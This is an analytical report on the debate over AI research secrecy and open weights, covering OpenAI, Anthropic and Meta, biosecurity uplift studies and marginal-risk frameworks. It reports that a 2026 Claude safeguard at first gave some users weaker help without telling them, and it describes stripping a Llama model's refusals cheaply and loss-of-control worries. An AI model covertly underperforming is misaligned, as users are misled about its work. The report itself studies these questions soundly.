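Alexander also said that his argument depends on AI being hard to control and on a "hard takeoff", in which AI goes from roughly the intelligence of a cow to far beyond human in a very short time. If AI improves slowly and is easy to control, he thought OpenAI's plan made sense, because it would stop one company from having all the power. If AI improves quickly but stays obedient, misuse by a Dr. Evil becomes a concern. A critic could therefore answer him by showing that takeoff will be slow or control easy, but not by showing that criminals have no use for a particular model.

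Bill Hibbard, who was campaigning for transparency in AI, discussed takeoff in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). He expected the first human-level AI to require large-scale computing resources. If that is right, a careless individual can't build one from published code.

Ten years later, Alexander accepted much the same point. In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026), where he describes himself as neutral about open weights, he explains that he and other early objectors "didn't know about compute, training, or scaling yet". They thought of AI as an algorithm that could leak, making anyone with a copy a frontier laboratory. He now thinks people who download a model can use it "but not improve upon it".

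That last remark is too strong, since people who download weights can fine-tune them. The need for computing power limits who Dr. Amoral could be, but a company or government with large data centres can still use a published method. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, another early critique, had applied the objection to organisations. It argued that by sharing results, OpenAI was making it easier to create close competitors to DeepMind, then the leading laboratory, and that some of them might care less about safety. Alexander's correction weakens this version much less.

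### "Yup"

On 2 January 2016 Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, sent Musk a link to Alexander's essay, warned that open-sourcing AI might make the world less safe, and asked for counter-arguments. Musk forwarded the message, and Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, replied the same day. The exchange became an exhibit in the lawsuit Musk v. Altman, and Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reproduces it.

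Sutskever fairly summarised the essay as arguing that, if there is a hard takeoff and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, open-sourcing everything helps "someone unscrupulous with access to overwhelming amount of hardware" to build the unsafe kind. He didn't dispute the argument. He wrote that "it will make sense to start being less open" as OpenAI got closer to building AI, and that the "Open" in the name meant only that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, to which Musk replied "Yup".

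This shows that OpenAI's leaders knew of the acceleration reason three years before GPT-2 and partly accepted it. It doesn't show that they acted on it in 2019, because the email is about a later stage and mentions no particular model. Sutskever also added that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes", so self-interest was part of the plan from the start. OpenAI (2024) published the exchange to show that Musk had never thought the mission required open-sourcing advanced AI, but it ended the quotation in the body of its post just before that remark.

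### What developers kept back after GPT-3

OpenAI announced GPT-3, a much larger successor to GPT-2, in 2020. Of nine prominent large language models announced by 2022, five came without their training code and only one, GPT-NeoX-20B, came with its full dataset. Yet the developers almost always described the architecture and training settings in detail. EleutherAI, the volunteer group that built GPT-NeoX-20B, lacked the resources to search for good settings itself, so it based its settings on GPT-3's.

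Someone who wanted to avoid speeding up the field would have held back those details first. The pattern fits concern about misuse better, and the developers also cited misuse. Google, DeepMind and OpenAI all based publication decisions partly on it. Iulia Turc, a former software engineer at Google Research, said ethical concerns were the most important reason Google kept its language models private, and that managers were genuinely worried about the models "falling into the wrong hands". Turc admitted that this can sound like public relations. But Google was also reluctant to put such models into its own products, which is hard to explain if its motive was purely commercial.

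It is harder to tell why other companies withheld their models. AI21 Labs said it wanted to accelerate AI development and widen access to it, but kept the weights of its largest model private. It sells access to its models, so it had a commercial reason to keep the weights private whatever it thought about speeding up the field. Nvidia had released Megatron's code but not its weights. It makes money when people train models on its chips, and with a free model some of them would not have needed to train their own. A developer's stated reason is therefore better evidence when acting on it goes against the developer's own interests.

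### Conjecture and EleutherAI

Connor Leahy, the student who decided against publishing his copy of GPT-2, later co-founded EleutherAI, which released large models to the public. He also co-founded Conjecture, a safety research company that said in 2022 it would not release its models by default.

Conjecture's reason for secrecy was to avoid accelerating AI, with misuse hardly a factor, and its concern was with ideas more than models. Its staff thought that anyone doing serious safety work on existing kinds of AI would almost certainly stumble on ways to make AI more capable, because unreliability is part of what makes current models less useful. Since nobody can take an idea back once it has spread, the company made secrecy the default and planned to decide case by case what to publish, with advice from outside safety researchers. It wanted each disclosure to be a deliberate choice and did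 not oppose publishing in general.

EleutherAI had argued the opposite in 2021. It said the dangerous facts about large language models were that they were possible and that they improved predictably with size, and that OpenAI had already revealed both. It thought releasing the weights of a familiar kind of model would add little, while researchers who could study a large model's internals would learn more about how to make such systems safe. EleutherAI expected this gain in safety to outweigh any time lost by speeding up the field. It would not, however, have released a model of unprecedented size or one that outperformed the best in the world.

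The two policies are more similar than they look, because both groups weighed the benefit to safety research against the risk of speeding up the field. Conjecture expected to discover new things, whereas EleutherAI mostly copied things that the leading laboratories already had. Someone could therefore consistently support both policies, as Leahy did. The remaining disagreement is over how much such copies speed anyone up.

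### GPT-4 and "acceleration risk"

OpenAI launched GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 and disclosed far less about it than about its predecessors. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) leaves out the model's size, architecture, hardware, computing power, data and training method, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models.

OpenAI didn't explain which safety implications it meant. Direct misuse is a poor explanation for leaving out a parameter count, because a criminal can't do anything with one. Fear of helping less careful developers catch up would explain the omission well, and so would an ordinary wish to stay ahead of Google.

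The accompanying *GPT-4 System Card*, which sets out the model's risks and OpenAI's precautions, is much more explicit. Its "Acceleration" section defines "acceleration risk" as the risk that racing leads to lower safety standards, the spread of bad norms and "accelerated AI timelines". Only the last is frontier speed-up. The other two are about how carefully developers behave while they race, so OpenAI's term is broader than the acceleration reason defined earlier. OpenAI gave this risk as one reason it spent six months on safety work before the launch.

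OpenAI also recruited forecasters, chosen for their records in forecasting competitions, to predict how changes to the launch, including its timing, its publicity and the way OpenAI sold access, would affect concrete indicators of acceleration risk. They predicted that several changes would reduce the risk, including waiting another six months and publicizing the launch less than OpenAI had publicized GPT-3. Based on its recent launches, OpenAI cautioned that keeping quiet may not help much when a model does something new that people can easily try. It was probably thinking of ChatGPT, which had become a sensation a few months earlier.

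In a separate evaluation of international effects, OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 would most likely affect other countries by increasing demand there for competing products. It also listed factors that could intensify acceleration, including government innovation policies and the know-how that scientists pass on to each other in person.

Developers rarely commission forecasts like these. But OpenAI did not publish the indicators or the size of the predicted effects, so readers can't tell whether waiting another six months would have slowed the field by a week or a year. It called the method experimental and launched without the extra delay. The section discusses only when and how to launch the model. OpenAI never wrote that it was withholding the architecture to reduce acceleration risk, although someone reading the two documents together could easily assume so.

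Sutskever, by then OpenAI's chief scientist, gave a different account in interviews. In *With GPT-4, OpenAI's chief scientist says the company has 'a recipe'* (Kahn, 2023), he said OpenAI was secretive mainly because "it is simply a competitive environment" and it didn't want rivals to copy its achievement quickly. He told Vincent, in *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research*, that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side". In Stanford eCorner's *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023), recorded that April, an interviewer asked whether safety or money had driven the decision. He again pointed to competition, saying GPT-4 was in "the competitive phase".

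He said safety would later become the main reason for withholding research, and the safety reason he described was largely misuse. He told Vincent that it would one day be easy, "if one wanted", to do a great deal of harm with these models. At Stanford, his example was an AI that could set up a biological research laboratory by itself. He didn't mention timelines in any of the three. People rarely claim a commercial motive falsely when they could claim a nobler one, so his account deserves a good deal of weight. But it is odd given the 2016 email that he told Vincent OpenAI had been "flat out" wrong to share its research, since he had planned from the first month to stop sharing it.

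Critics of the secrecy mostly said that it made GPT-4 harder to use safely. Ben Schmidt of the company Nomic AI told Vincent that people need to know what a model was trained on before they can judge where it will fail. William Falcon of Lightning AI granted that OpenAI had every right to make a business decision, but asked how researchers were supposed to suggest fixes. These are real costs of secrecy, but they don't show whether disclosure would have helped competitors, which Falcon more or less assumed. Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, came closest to addressing speed. Whittlestone worried that capabilities were advancing faster than society could adapt and thought OpenAI had good reasons for secrecy, but did not want companies to make such decisions alone.

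### Anthropic's policy, then and now

Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, gave acceleration as a reason for withholding research more clearly than OpenAI did. *Core views on AI safety* (2023), published six days before the GPT-4 launch, divided the company's research into work that makes AI more capable and work on making it safe. The company generally didn't publish the first kind, such as more efficient ways to train language models, "because we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress".

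Anthropic applied the same thinking to demonstrations. It trained the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began to offer Claude to the public once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed, which fits a concern about speeding up the frontier. The 2022 delay is the best evidence that Anthropic meant what it said, because holding back a finished product for months costs a company far more than keeping its methods secret.

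Anthropic limited what it published and demonstrated, but it argued in the same statement that it had to build frontier models to study their safety. According to *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Anthropic's leaders had given early investors and staff the impression that the company would not push the frontier, and it then released Claude 3 Opus and later models that did, without clearly acknowledging a change of policy.

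By 2026 Anthropic was withholding Claude's help as well as papers. In the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, it announced safeguards that make Claude less useful to people trying to build frontier language models. It said it worried about accelerating AI development overall, and in particular about helping other developers build equally risky systems "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". At first, in a narrow set of cases, Claude would give weaker help without telling the user.

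There was an outcry. *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, an essay in the newsletter Interconnects, called this "the damaging part of the safety story". Within two days Anthropic apologised and made the safeguard visible, so users can see when an older model takes over their request. Willison (2026) welcomed the change but wanted the whole category of refusals gone. Anthropic could concede the complaint about deceiving customers without giving up anything on acceleration, whereas Willison's remaining objection is to the policy itself.

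*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on LessWrong, notes that one can read the restriction as competitive, as a safety measure, or as "a little from column A, a little from column B". Anthropic's motive has become harder to tell. In 2023 it talked about the rate of progress in general, but in 2026 its particular concern was other developers, which amounts to a worry that they will catch up. A company that wanted to keep its lead for money would impose the same restriction.

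By November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had spent about 11 weeks studying how fast Anthropic was developing AI. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). During the study, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the industry to slow down. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public.

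Anthropic had the right to redact METR's findings. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it had redacted confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

One consistent principle is to tell the public how fast AI is moving but not how to make it move faster. Anthropic had followed it in September, when it published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, with figures on the share of its research that AI now does and how it divides its computing power. But evidence about why a laboratory has sped up often also shows others how to speed up. Outsiders who want to check METR's conclusion now lack much of that evidence, and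 they can't judge how much of it would have helped a competitor.

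## What was the argument over Llama's weights about?

Meta was releasing more of its work while OpenAI and Anthropic were disclosing less. In February 2023 it announced LLaMA, a language model whose largest version had 65 billion parameters, and let approved researchers download the weights. Within days someone posted the full model on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network, where anyone could copy it. According to Vice, as cited by Guzman (2023), this was the first time a major technology company's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public. Meta said it would continue open research, and over the next two years it deliberately published the weights of much stronger models.

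People who objected to Meta releasing Llama's weights mostly cited misuse, at least in public. Meta's defenders mostly responded about misuse too, but they tended to discuss the models that existed then, while their critics were discussing later ones.

### The senators' letter

Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the senior Democrat and Republican on the Senate's technology subcommittee, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, on 6 June 2023. Their letter (US Senate, 2023) is entirely about misuse. They feared spam, fraud, malware, harassment and invasions of privacy. They noted that ChatGPT refused to write a note from someone pretending to be a person's son and begging for money, while LLaMA wrote it. The senators acknowledged that criminals misused closed models too, but thought a company could correct a closed model once abuse began, whereas a downloaded one "will always be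 available to bad actors".

The senators, if anything, favoured faster AI development. They praised open-source software for furthering science and worried that concentrating AI in a few companies would stifle innovation. In their nine numbered questions, they never asked whether LLaMA would help other developers. They came closest to raising a concern about precedent when they asked whether Meta had a policy for deciding which models were too capable to publish.

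The senators' example shows that LLaMA lacked safeguards, but not that it gave fraudsters anything new, since a fraudster can write such a note unaided in a few minutes. A model might matter a good deal to someone who wants ten thousand different notes, but the senators didn't make that argument.

### The protest outside Meta's office

In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2 for research and commercial use. Confino (2023), in *Mark Zuckerberg just made Meta's A.I. models open source*, contrasted Meta with OpenAI, which had come to see its earlier openness as "just not wise". Meta had trained one version of Llama 2 to refuse harmful requests but also published a base version without that training.

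On 29 September protesters gathered outside Meta's office in San Francisco to demand that it stop releasing Llama's weights. In their announcement, published as insideHPC's *Protestors to Meta AI* (2023), they called the releases "irreversible proliferation", because nobody can recall weights even if the model turns out to be unsafe. They listed phishing, cyberattacks, dangerous chemicals and biological attacks as harms. They also warned that developers were increasingly turning language models into agents that act without a human in the loop. That suggests loss of control rather than misuse, but the next sentence of the announcement returns to malicious users. Irreversibility makes any kind of mistake permanent, so it isn't a separate reason for withholding weights.

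The evidence suggests that the protest was not mainly about acceleration, although its organiser, Holly Elmore, was also campaigning for a pause in AI development. The protesters asked Meta to stop publishing weights, but did not ask it to stop training models or to keep its methods secret. Elmore compared AI with medicines and aircraft, which regulators check before anyone may sell them. She also treated the release of weights and the pause as separate messages. She found weights hard to explain to the public and planned to go back to the simpler demand for a pause.

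The protesters could have used the acceleration argument, which had come up in an online discussion before the event. One commenter suggested that open release could let capabilities researchers run better experiments and let volunteers write faster training code, but doubted that other laboratories could learn much from LLaMA. The protest announcement mentioned neither point.

Some people who sympathised with the protest disliked its claim that Meta's models were already unsafe. They thought Llama 2 was much less dangerous than that implied, and wanted the protesters to say they objected to the policy because of what it would mean for future models. They expected false alarms now to make people less willing to believe later warnings.

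### Seventeen people and a model without safeguards

The experiment that both sides would cite most came a month later. Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023), in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, asked what would happen if a developer carefully safeguarded a very capable future model and then published its weights. They had no such model, so they used Llama 2, which already refused openly malicious requests. If participants made only requests of that kind, the researchers reasoned, Llama 2 would behave like a well-guarded future model, and a copy with the refusals removed would show what the safeguards had blocked.

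The researchers recruited 17 people in the Boston area through professional networks, from complete novices to graduate students in biology. Each played a terrorist trying to find out how to obtain an influenza virus that once caused a pandemic, and admitted to being a terrorist in every message. The researchers chose a virus that they thought unlikely to cause a severe pandemic today. Participants questioned two versions of the largest Llama 2 model side by side. "Base" was Meta's own chat version, with its refusals intact. "Spicy" was a version an outside developer had retrained to answer anything. The researchers trained Spicy further on scientific papers, which made little difference. Participants could also search the web, and had between one and three hours.

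Base almost always refused, while Spicy nearly always tried to help, sometimes after a remark about ethics. Only 11 of the 17 participants kept strictly to openly malicious questions. Gopal and colleagues marked the transcripts against a private checklist of the information a real attacker would need. Nobody obtained all of it, though one participant came very close. The researchers then asked Spicy the right questions at the points where participants had got stuck, and each time it could supply the missing information. In their own tests, Spicy could take a user through the easiest route in half an hour if the user could recognise and ignore its mistakes. Many participants could not, and they lost a lot of time chasing references the model had invented. Still, all but one reported that Spicy was much more helpful than Base.

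The retraining that removed Spicy's safeguards cost about $200, whereas Gopal and colleagues estimated that training Llama 2 cost around $5 million. They concluded that releasing the weights of sufficiently capable future models would spread the means to acquire biological weapons, "no matter how robustly safeguarded" those models were. They wrote that the models of 2023 were arguably not yet that capable. They proposed liability rather than a ban. Developers who released weights, or failed to stop thieves from taking them, would be liable for any catastrophe above a set size and would have to carry insurance against it.

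The experiment has a large gap because no group attempted the same task with a search engine alone. Comparing Base with Spicy measures how much the refusals held back, but not what Spicy adds to a search engine.

### The critique and the reply

That autumn, a blogger who writes as 1a3orn made this gap central to a long critique of policy papers that recommended limits on open models because of biological risk. 1a3orn argued that the experiments these papers cited had no control groups. Open Philanthropy had funded several of those experiments, including the hackathon. If the researchers' conclusion was about future models, 1a3orn said, their experiment was barely relevant and they needed to make an argument about the future. 1a3orn also complained that nobody was weighing the benefits. The 2001 anthrax attacks killed five people, and 1a3orn argued that if open models sped up cures for several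 cancers, the benefit might outweigh even a hundred such attacks.

One of the hackathon study's authors, speaking personally, agreed that a control group with only Google would have made the study substantially more rigorous, and said the team had discussed having one and decided against it. The author also accepted that the study does not show that the open models of 2023 made biological terrorism significantly easier for non-experts. But the author still defended the claim about future models, arguing that a language model is useful less as a store of facts than as a cheap expert that can explain and plan. The author asked whether people who were sure that such a tutor would not help a terrorist would also bet that it would have no effect on drug research over the next three to ten years. In another reply, an author said that readers had misunderstood which models the paper was about, and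 that the team was revising it to clarify this.

1a3orn doubted that a tutor in making weapons would be much more useful than a tutor in biotechnology, since almost every question an attacker needs answered can also be asked in an innocent form. A closed model would answer the innocent form, so keeping weights private would achieve little. Other critics thought that attackers mostly lack equipment, materials and practical skill that text cannot teach. Critics also objected that requiring insurance would amount to a ban, much as compulsory catastrophe cover in 1995 would have killed off open-source software.

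This exchange made more progress than most in the debate. Both sides were arguing about misuse, but one was talking about Llama 2 and the other about its successors. Once they had sorted that out, they agreed on what the experiment showed. They still disagreed about whether a lack of good advice is what holds back would-be attackers, and whether closed models would in practice refuse to give it. The reply also did not refute 1a3orn's complaint that supporters of restrictions wanted governments to begin acting soon but based their case on models that might be many years away.

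### LeCun's two answers

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was the most prominent defender of open weights. In January 2024 TIME asked him what would happen when powerful tools reached people who wanted to misuse them. He cited a new report by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which had found that current language models did not make biological attacks easier to plan. He thought this was because the models mostly repeated public text that anyone could find with Google. His answer directly addressed the misuse reason and had better experimental support than the opposing claim.

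LeCun then gave another answer for future systems, which he said were "a different story". One option was to keep the technology secret and hope that malicious people would not get it. He preferred to open it as widely as possible "so that progress is as fast as possible" and the bad guys are left behind. LeCun was offering faster progress as the remedy, while the acceleration reason treats it as the danger. His answer did address the question, which had been about misuse, but it would have alarmed someone who wanted more time to make AI safe.

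It is also an incomplete answer about misuse. The bad guys can download the same weights as everyone else, so openness alone doesn't keep them behind. Defenders would need more people or more computing power to stay ahead. LeCun expected "my good AI against your bad AI" to work as police and armies do. The interviewer objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, which open AI would take away. LeCun replied that Americans can buy guns.

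LeCun also told the journalist Steven Levy, according to Business Insider, that he thought even wealthy states were unlikely to get control of open-source AI, and that China lacked the means because of the American embargo on AI chips. A shortage of chips limits who can train a leading model, but it matters much less to someone who has downloaded a model Meta has already trained.

LeCun could also be wrong about what his opponents feared. He once answered a critic's argument about misuse with a reply about loss of control. He wrote on Twitter that people were so worried about AI only because of the myth of the hard takeoff, the sudden leap to superhuman intelligence on which Scott Alexander had rested his case in 2015. Wright (2024), in *Meta's Dangerously Carefree AI Chief*, called this "preposterously misleading". Many critics of open weights had in mind ordinary disasters that don't require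 a hard takeoff, such as an engineered disease or an attack on the financial system.

Wright's own worry was that open models would speed up a technology whose effects society needs time to absorb. He said this "isn't a big talking point on the anti-open-source side", and thought it should be. Wright described himself as undecided about open models, so he had no obvious reason to play down what their opponents said. His remark is good evidence that acceleration was still a minor theme in the public argument over Llama in March 2024.

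### Measuring what a release adds

The dispute over the hackathon centred on marginal risk, meaning the risk that open models add to what exists without them. In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for assessing it. The analyst first identifies the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources, then describes the risk without open models, and then lists the defences already in place. The fourth step is to look for evidence that open models add to the risk. The fifth is to assess how easily society could defend itself against the added risk, and the sixth is to state what the analyst has assumed and does not know.

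Kapoor and colleagues applied this to seven published studies and found six incomplete. They credited the hackathon study with identifying a threat but found that it gave no account of the existing risk and no evidence of marginal risk. They added that an incomplete study isn't necessarily flawed, but it cannot establish by itself that open models make the world more dangerous.

Kapoor and colleagues also applied the method to two cases, and it counted in favour of open models in one and against them in the other. The first was searching software automatically for flaws. Attackers had long had free tools for this, defenders could use the same models on systems they knew better, and in early 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that criminals had succeeded with open models. They judged the marginal risk low. The second was making sexual images of real people without their consent.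 Open image models let unskilled people do what had once taken some skill with Photoshop. Many of the models could run on a laptop or even a phone, users could easily get round the safeguards, and there were already real victims. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk considerable and the defences weak.

The American government soon adopted the idea. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had called for a report on open weights, which the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, wrote after gathering 332 public comments. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) counts a risk as marginal only if it is greater with open weights than with closed ones, greater than the risk from other technology such as search engines, and greater than the risk from models whose weights are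 already public.

NTIA judged that no model of the time, open or closed, gave more help with biological or chemical weapons than public sources on the internet did. It was less sure about cyberattacks, and noted that Llama 2 may have helped attackers steal employees' login details. It concluded that the evidence was not enough to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It advised the government to keep collecting evidence and to be ready to act on it, if necessary by restricting access to some models. NTIA acknowledged that, under this plan, the government might get proof of danger only after someone had released the dangerous model.

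### What marginal risk leaves out

Kapoor and colleagues define marginal risk in terms of intentional misuse, and they set aside AI takeover scenarios in a footnote. They count faster innovation and faster science as benefits. They say their method is not enough to decide whether to release a model, because it does not provide a way to weigh benefits against risks and cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of. Reading "low marginal risk" as "safe to release" therefore goes beyond what they claim.

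The method compares what an attacker can do with a model to what the attacker could do before. Someone worried about acceleration needs the same comparison for developers, measured in months of progress or dollars saved. An analyst could make that comparison, but the studies of phishing and biological weapons don't show whether Llama sped up AI.

NTIA's third condition creates a less obvious problem with precedent. If ten models were released in a row, each slightly more capable than the last, every release would add very little compared with the one before it. All ten might pass, although hardly anyone would have agreed to go from the first to the tenth in one step. NTIA warned that the existence of one unsafe model doesn't make it wise to publish another, but it recommended comparing future models with those already out. People who want caution to become a habit early worry about this kind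 of sequence.

Loss of control fits badly because the first step requires a malicious person, and there may not be one. NTIA went a little further than Kapoor and colleagues here. The executive order defined the models NTIA had to study to include those that could evade human control through deception, and NTIA mentioned that open weights might let some developers ignore good safety practice, leading to "a race to the bottom".

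NTIA also directly discussed one form of acceleration, which this report calls catch-up. Under geopolitical risks, it warned that "countries of concern" could use American models to save the cost of training, learn from how those models were built, and so reduce some of the effect of American chip export controls. NTIA feared that this would strengthen rival armies and intelligence services. That fear is different from the fear of having less time to make AI safe, and people can hold one without the other.

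### Zuckerberg's letter of July 2024

On 23 July 2024, Meta released Llama 3.1, the largest version of which had 405 billion parameters, and Zuckerberg published a letter called *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. According to Platformer's *Meta unleashes its Llama*, some investors were by then arguing that the Biden administration was preparing to effectively outlaw open models. Zuckerberg's letter is the fullest statement of Meta's case, and in it he used different arguments for different dangers.

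Zuckerberg gave two arguments about misuse. The first was about marginal risk. In a passage included in Hugging Face's *9 Notable Quotes From Mark Zuckerberg's Essay in Favor of Open Source AI*, he wrote that people should start by asking whether a model can do more harm than information quickly found on Google. His second argument, about the balance of power, was that if everyone has models of a similar generation, "which open source promotes", governments and large institutions can use their greater computing power to keep malicious people in check.

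Zuckerberg treated both accidents and science-fiction scenarios in which AI turns on humanity as unintentional harm. He argued that open models should be safer in this respect because many people can examine them. This is a fair argument about finding faults, but it does less to address the worry that a fault will appear in a copy that nobody monitors or can switch off.

Zuckerberg's second argument about misuse depends on catch-up, because catch-up is what gives everyone similar models. The argument holds for a criminal with a few processors but not for a government with as much computing power as the defenders, so he needed a different one for China. Hasnain's *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, on a personal site, reproduces the passage in which Zuckerberg said that closing American models to keep them from China "will not work and will only disadvantage the US and its allies". He wrote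 that China is good at espionage, that a model fits on a thumb drive, and that most technology companies are far from able to prevent theft.

This answers the catch-up reason, but only by claiming that withholding would fail. He didn't say it would be harmless for China to have the models, and researchers linked to the Chinese military were already building on an earlier Llama. The claim also depends on how well companies guard their weights, which they can improve. And even if spies could steal a model, publishing it makes the theft unnecessary and also gives the model to everyone who has no spies.

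Elsewhere in the letter, Zuckerberg reassured Meta's investors that open-sourcing a given model "isn't giving away a massive advantage" over the next best ones, because competition would stay close. Siegler thought this was a good argument at that stage of the race but expected the race to slow down eventually. If Zuckerberg was right, Llama 3.1 gave the leading developers little help, which matters for frontier speed-up as well as for Meta's profits. Zuckerberg didn't draw that conclusion himself. He assumed that faster progress was good and didn't discuss whether releasing models would leave less time to make later ones safe.

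### What is known about misuse now

Later studies made the comparison that the hackathon lacked, between people with a language model and people with only the internet. In May 2025 Anthropic reported a small trial in its system card for Claude Opus 4. Participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, and others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The plans written with Claude Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes a broader test, using problems that can be solved at a computer. Novices with language models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and on three of four tests they did better than experts with only the internet. Nine in ten said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information from the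 models despite the safeguards.

Laboratory work has so far given a different result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of real laboratory tasks. Of those with language models, 5.2 per cent completed the core series, compared with 6.6 per cent of those with only the internet, and the difference could easily be chance. The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, so a modest benefit is possible, but too few people finished in either group for the trial to detect one reliably. The trial also tested models from mid-2025, and those of late 2026 are far more capable.

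The evidence on cyberattacks comes from real attackers. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026) reports a warning from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which had seen "a marked rise" in attacks since September. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to closed ones. The centre said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have stopped nearly all of them. Open weights were one of at least two routes, so without open models some of these attackers would turn to resold accounts, presumably at a higher price and with some risk of being cut off.

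Some of the replies of 2023 and early 2024 have held up better than others. Critics of the hackathon are still right that it needed a control group. LeCun's claim that a model offers only what Google does was well supported when he made it, but it no longer holds for planning or for problems solved at a computer. Zuckerberg's proposed test, whether a model adds anything to what a search engine offers, is still the right one, but the answer is now less reassuring. The objection that practical skill is the real obstacle has the most support, at least for the models in the laboratory trial. 1a3orn's point about innocent questions also looks stronger now, because novices easily got what they wanted from models with safeguards.

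The hackathon paper also holds up fairly well. It predicted that better models would become useful tutors, and on written tasks they have. It was also right that people can strip the safeguards from published weights for very little money. But the trials mostly tested closed models, and they don't show that the help depended on open weights. Showing that would require comparing a stripped open model with the best closed model that an attacker could jailbreak or rent. The gap between the two is a matter of months at most, if Britain's AI Security Institute is right about how closely open models follow closed ones in cyber capabilities.

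### Meta changes its policy twice

A year after his letter, Zuckerberg sounded more cautious. In Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, published in July 2025, he wrote that AI far beyond human ability would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'*, took this as a sign that Meta might be preparing to scale back its open releases.

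Zuckerberg didn't say which safety concerns he meant. Misuse and loss of control would both fit. Acceleration would not fit well, because in the same letter he looked forward to superintelligence and said Meta had the resources to build it. A commercial motive is also possible. In 2024 he had argued that Meta gave up little by releasing a model because rivals had models nearly as good, and a company that hopes to pull ahead can't rely on that argument. But this motive is a guess from circumstances, and the reason Zuckerberg gave was safety.

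Meta moved back toward openness in August 2026. It released Muse Glimmer, an open model small enough for a personal computer, and said it planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market. Fortune (2026) reported that Zuckerberg now gave competition with foreign open models as the reason. He opposed restricting access to those models and wanted American ones to be "the best globally", which he thought required removing obstacles to American developers. He did not announce that the novel safety concerns of the year before had been resolved.

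His critics had also changed their emphasis. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that they accused him of not reckoning with the dangers of developing AI so fast. Anthony Aguirre, head of the AI safety nonprofit the Future of Life Institute, pointed to at least three recent occasions when AI models, including one of Meta's, had hacked other companies. In 2023 the senators had worried about how fraudsters would use LLaMA, and had counted faster innovation in its favour.

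## Do released weights speed up AI development?

Wright complained in March 2024 that opponents of open models hardly ever talked about speed. People on an online AI safety forum did discuss it that year. One of them had often heard that releasing weights brings forward general AI, meaning AI that can do most of what people can do, and asked whether this was true. The questioner doubted that the release of Meta's Llama or Elon Musk's xAI's Grok had saved anyone any time, because neither company had revealed an interesting new way to design or train a model.

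Some people agreed, though one still wanted developers to say at what point they would stop releasing weights. Others answered that weights matter for what people can do with them, even if people learn nothing new from them. Anyone who downloads a model can experiment cheaply, for example with scaffolding, the software that lets a language model use tools and work through long tasks. If general AI mainly lacked better scaffolding, thousands more experimenters could bring it closer. Free models might also become a standard component, as free operating systems did. People would build profitable products on them, and the profits would attract investment in more capable models.

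### Checking the examples

Microsoft researchers published LoRA in June 2021, before the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion came out in August 2022. One participant had the order reversed, having heard that Stable Diffusion led to LoRA. LoRA is a method of fine-tuning that needs relatively little computing power because it leaves a model's existing weights unchanged and trains a small number of extra ones. Stable Diffusion's users made it popular for images and worked out how best to apply it. Open release may still have helped a little with LoRA's development, since the Microsoft researchers tested it partly on GPT-2 and other models with public weights.

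ControlNet is a better example. In February 2023, Stanford researchers made an image generator follow a sketch or a human pose by copying part of Stable Diffusion and retraining the copy, which required the weights. But making image generators easier to direct has little to do with general AI. Participants also mentioned merging, or combining the weights of several models into one. The questioner thought merging had close to zero effect on overall progress, and that people would have made the useful advances in agents anyway by renting closed models.

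YaRN, which nobody in the discussion mentioned, is a stronger example of released weights speeding up AI development. In 2023 a group of independent researchers used Llama's weights to develop this method, which extends how much text a model can take in at once and requires little compute. The Chinese company DeepSeek later used it, and so did OpenAI in gpt-oss, an open-weight model from August 2025. An outsider's improvement to a released model can therefore reach a leading developer. This doesn't show that the frontier moved sooner, because Anthropic was selling a model that could read about 75,000 words at once before YaRN came out.

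### What the weights reveal and what a paper reveals

Releasing weights always discloses the model's architecture, since nobody could run the model without it. Other developers learned from Grok's weights how many layers it had and that it was a "mixture of experts", which uses only some of its weights for each word. Google researchers had published that design for language models in 2017. Weights don't show which data the developer chose, how it rewarded the model during training, or what it tried that failed. This information is often more useful to a competitor than the architecture, and a developer may publish all of it in a paper.

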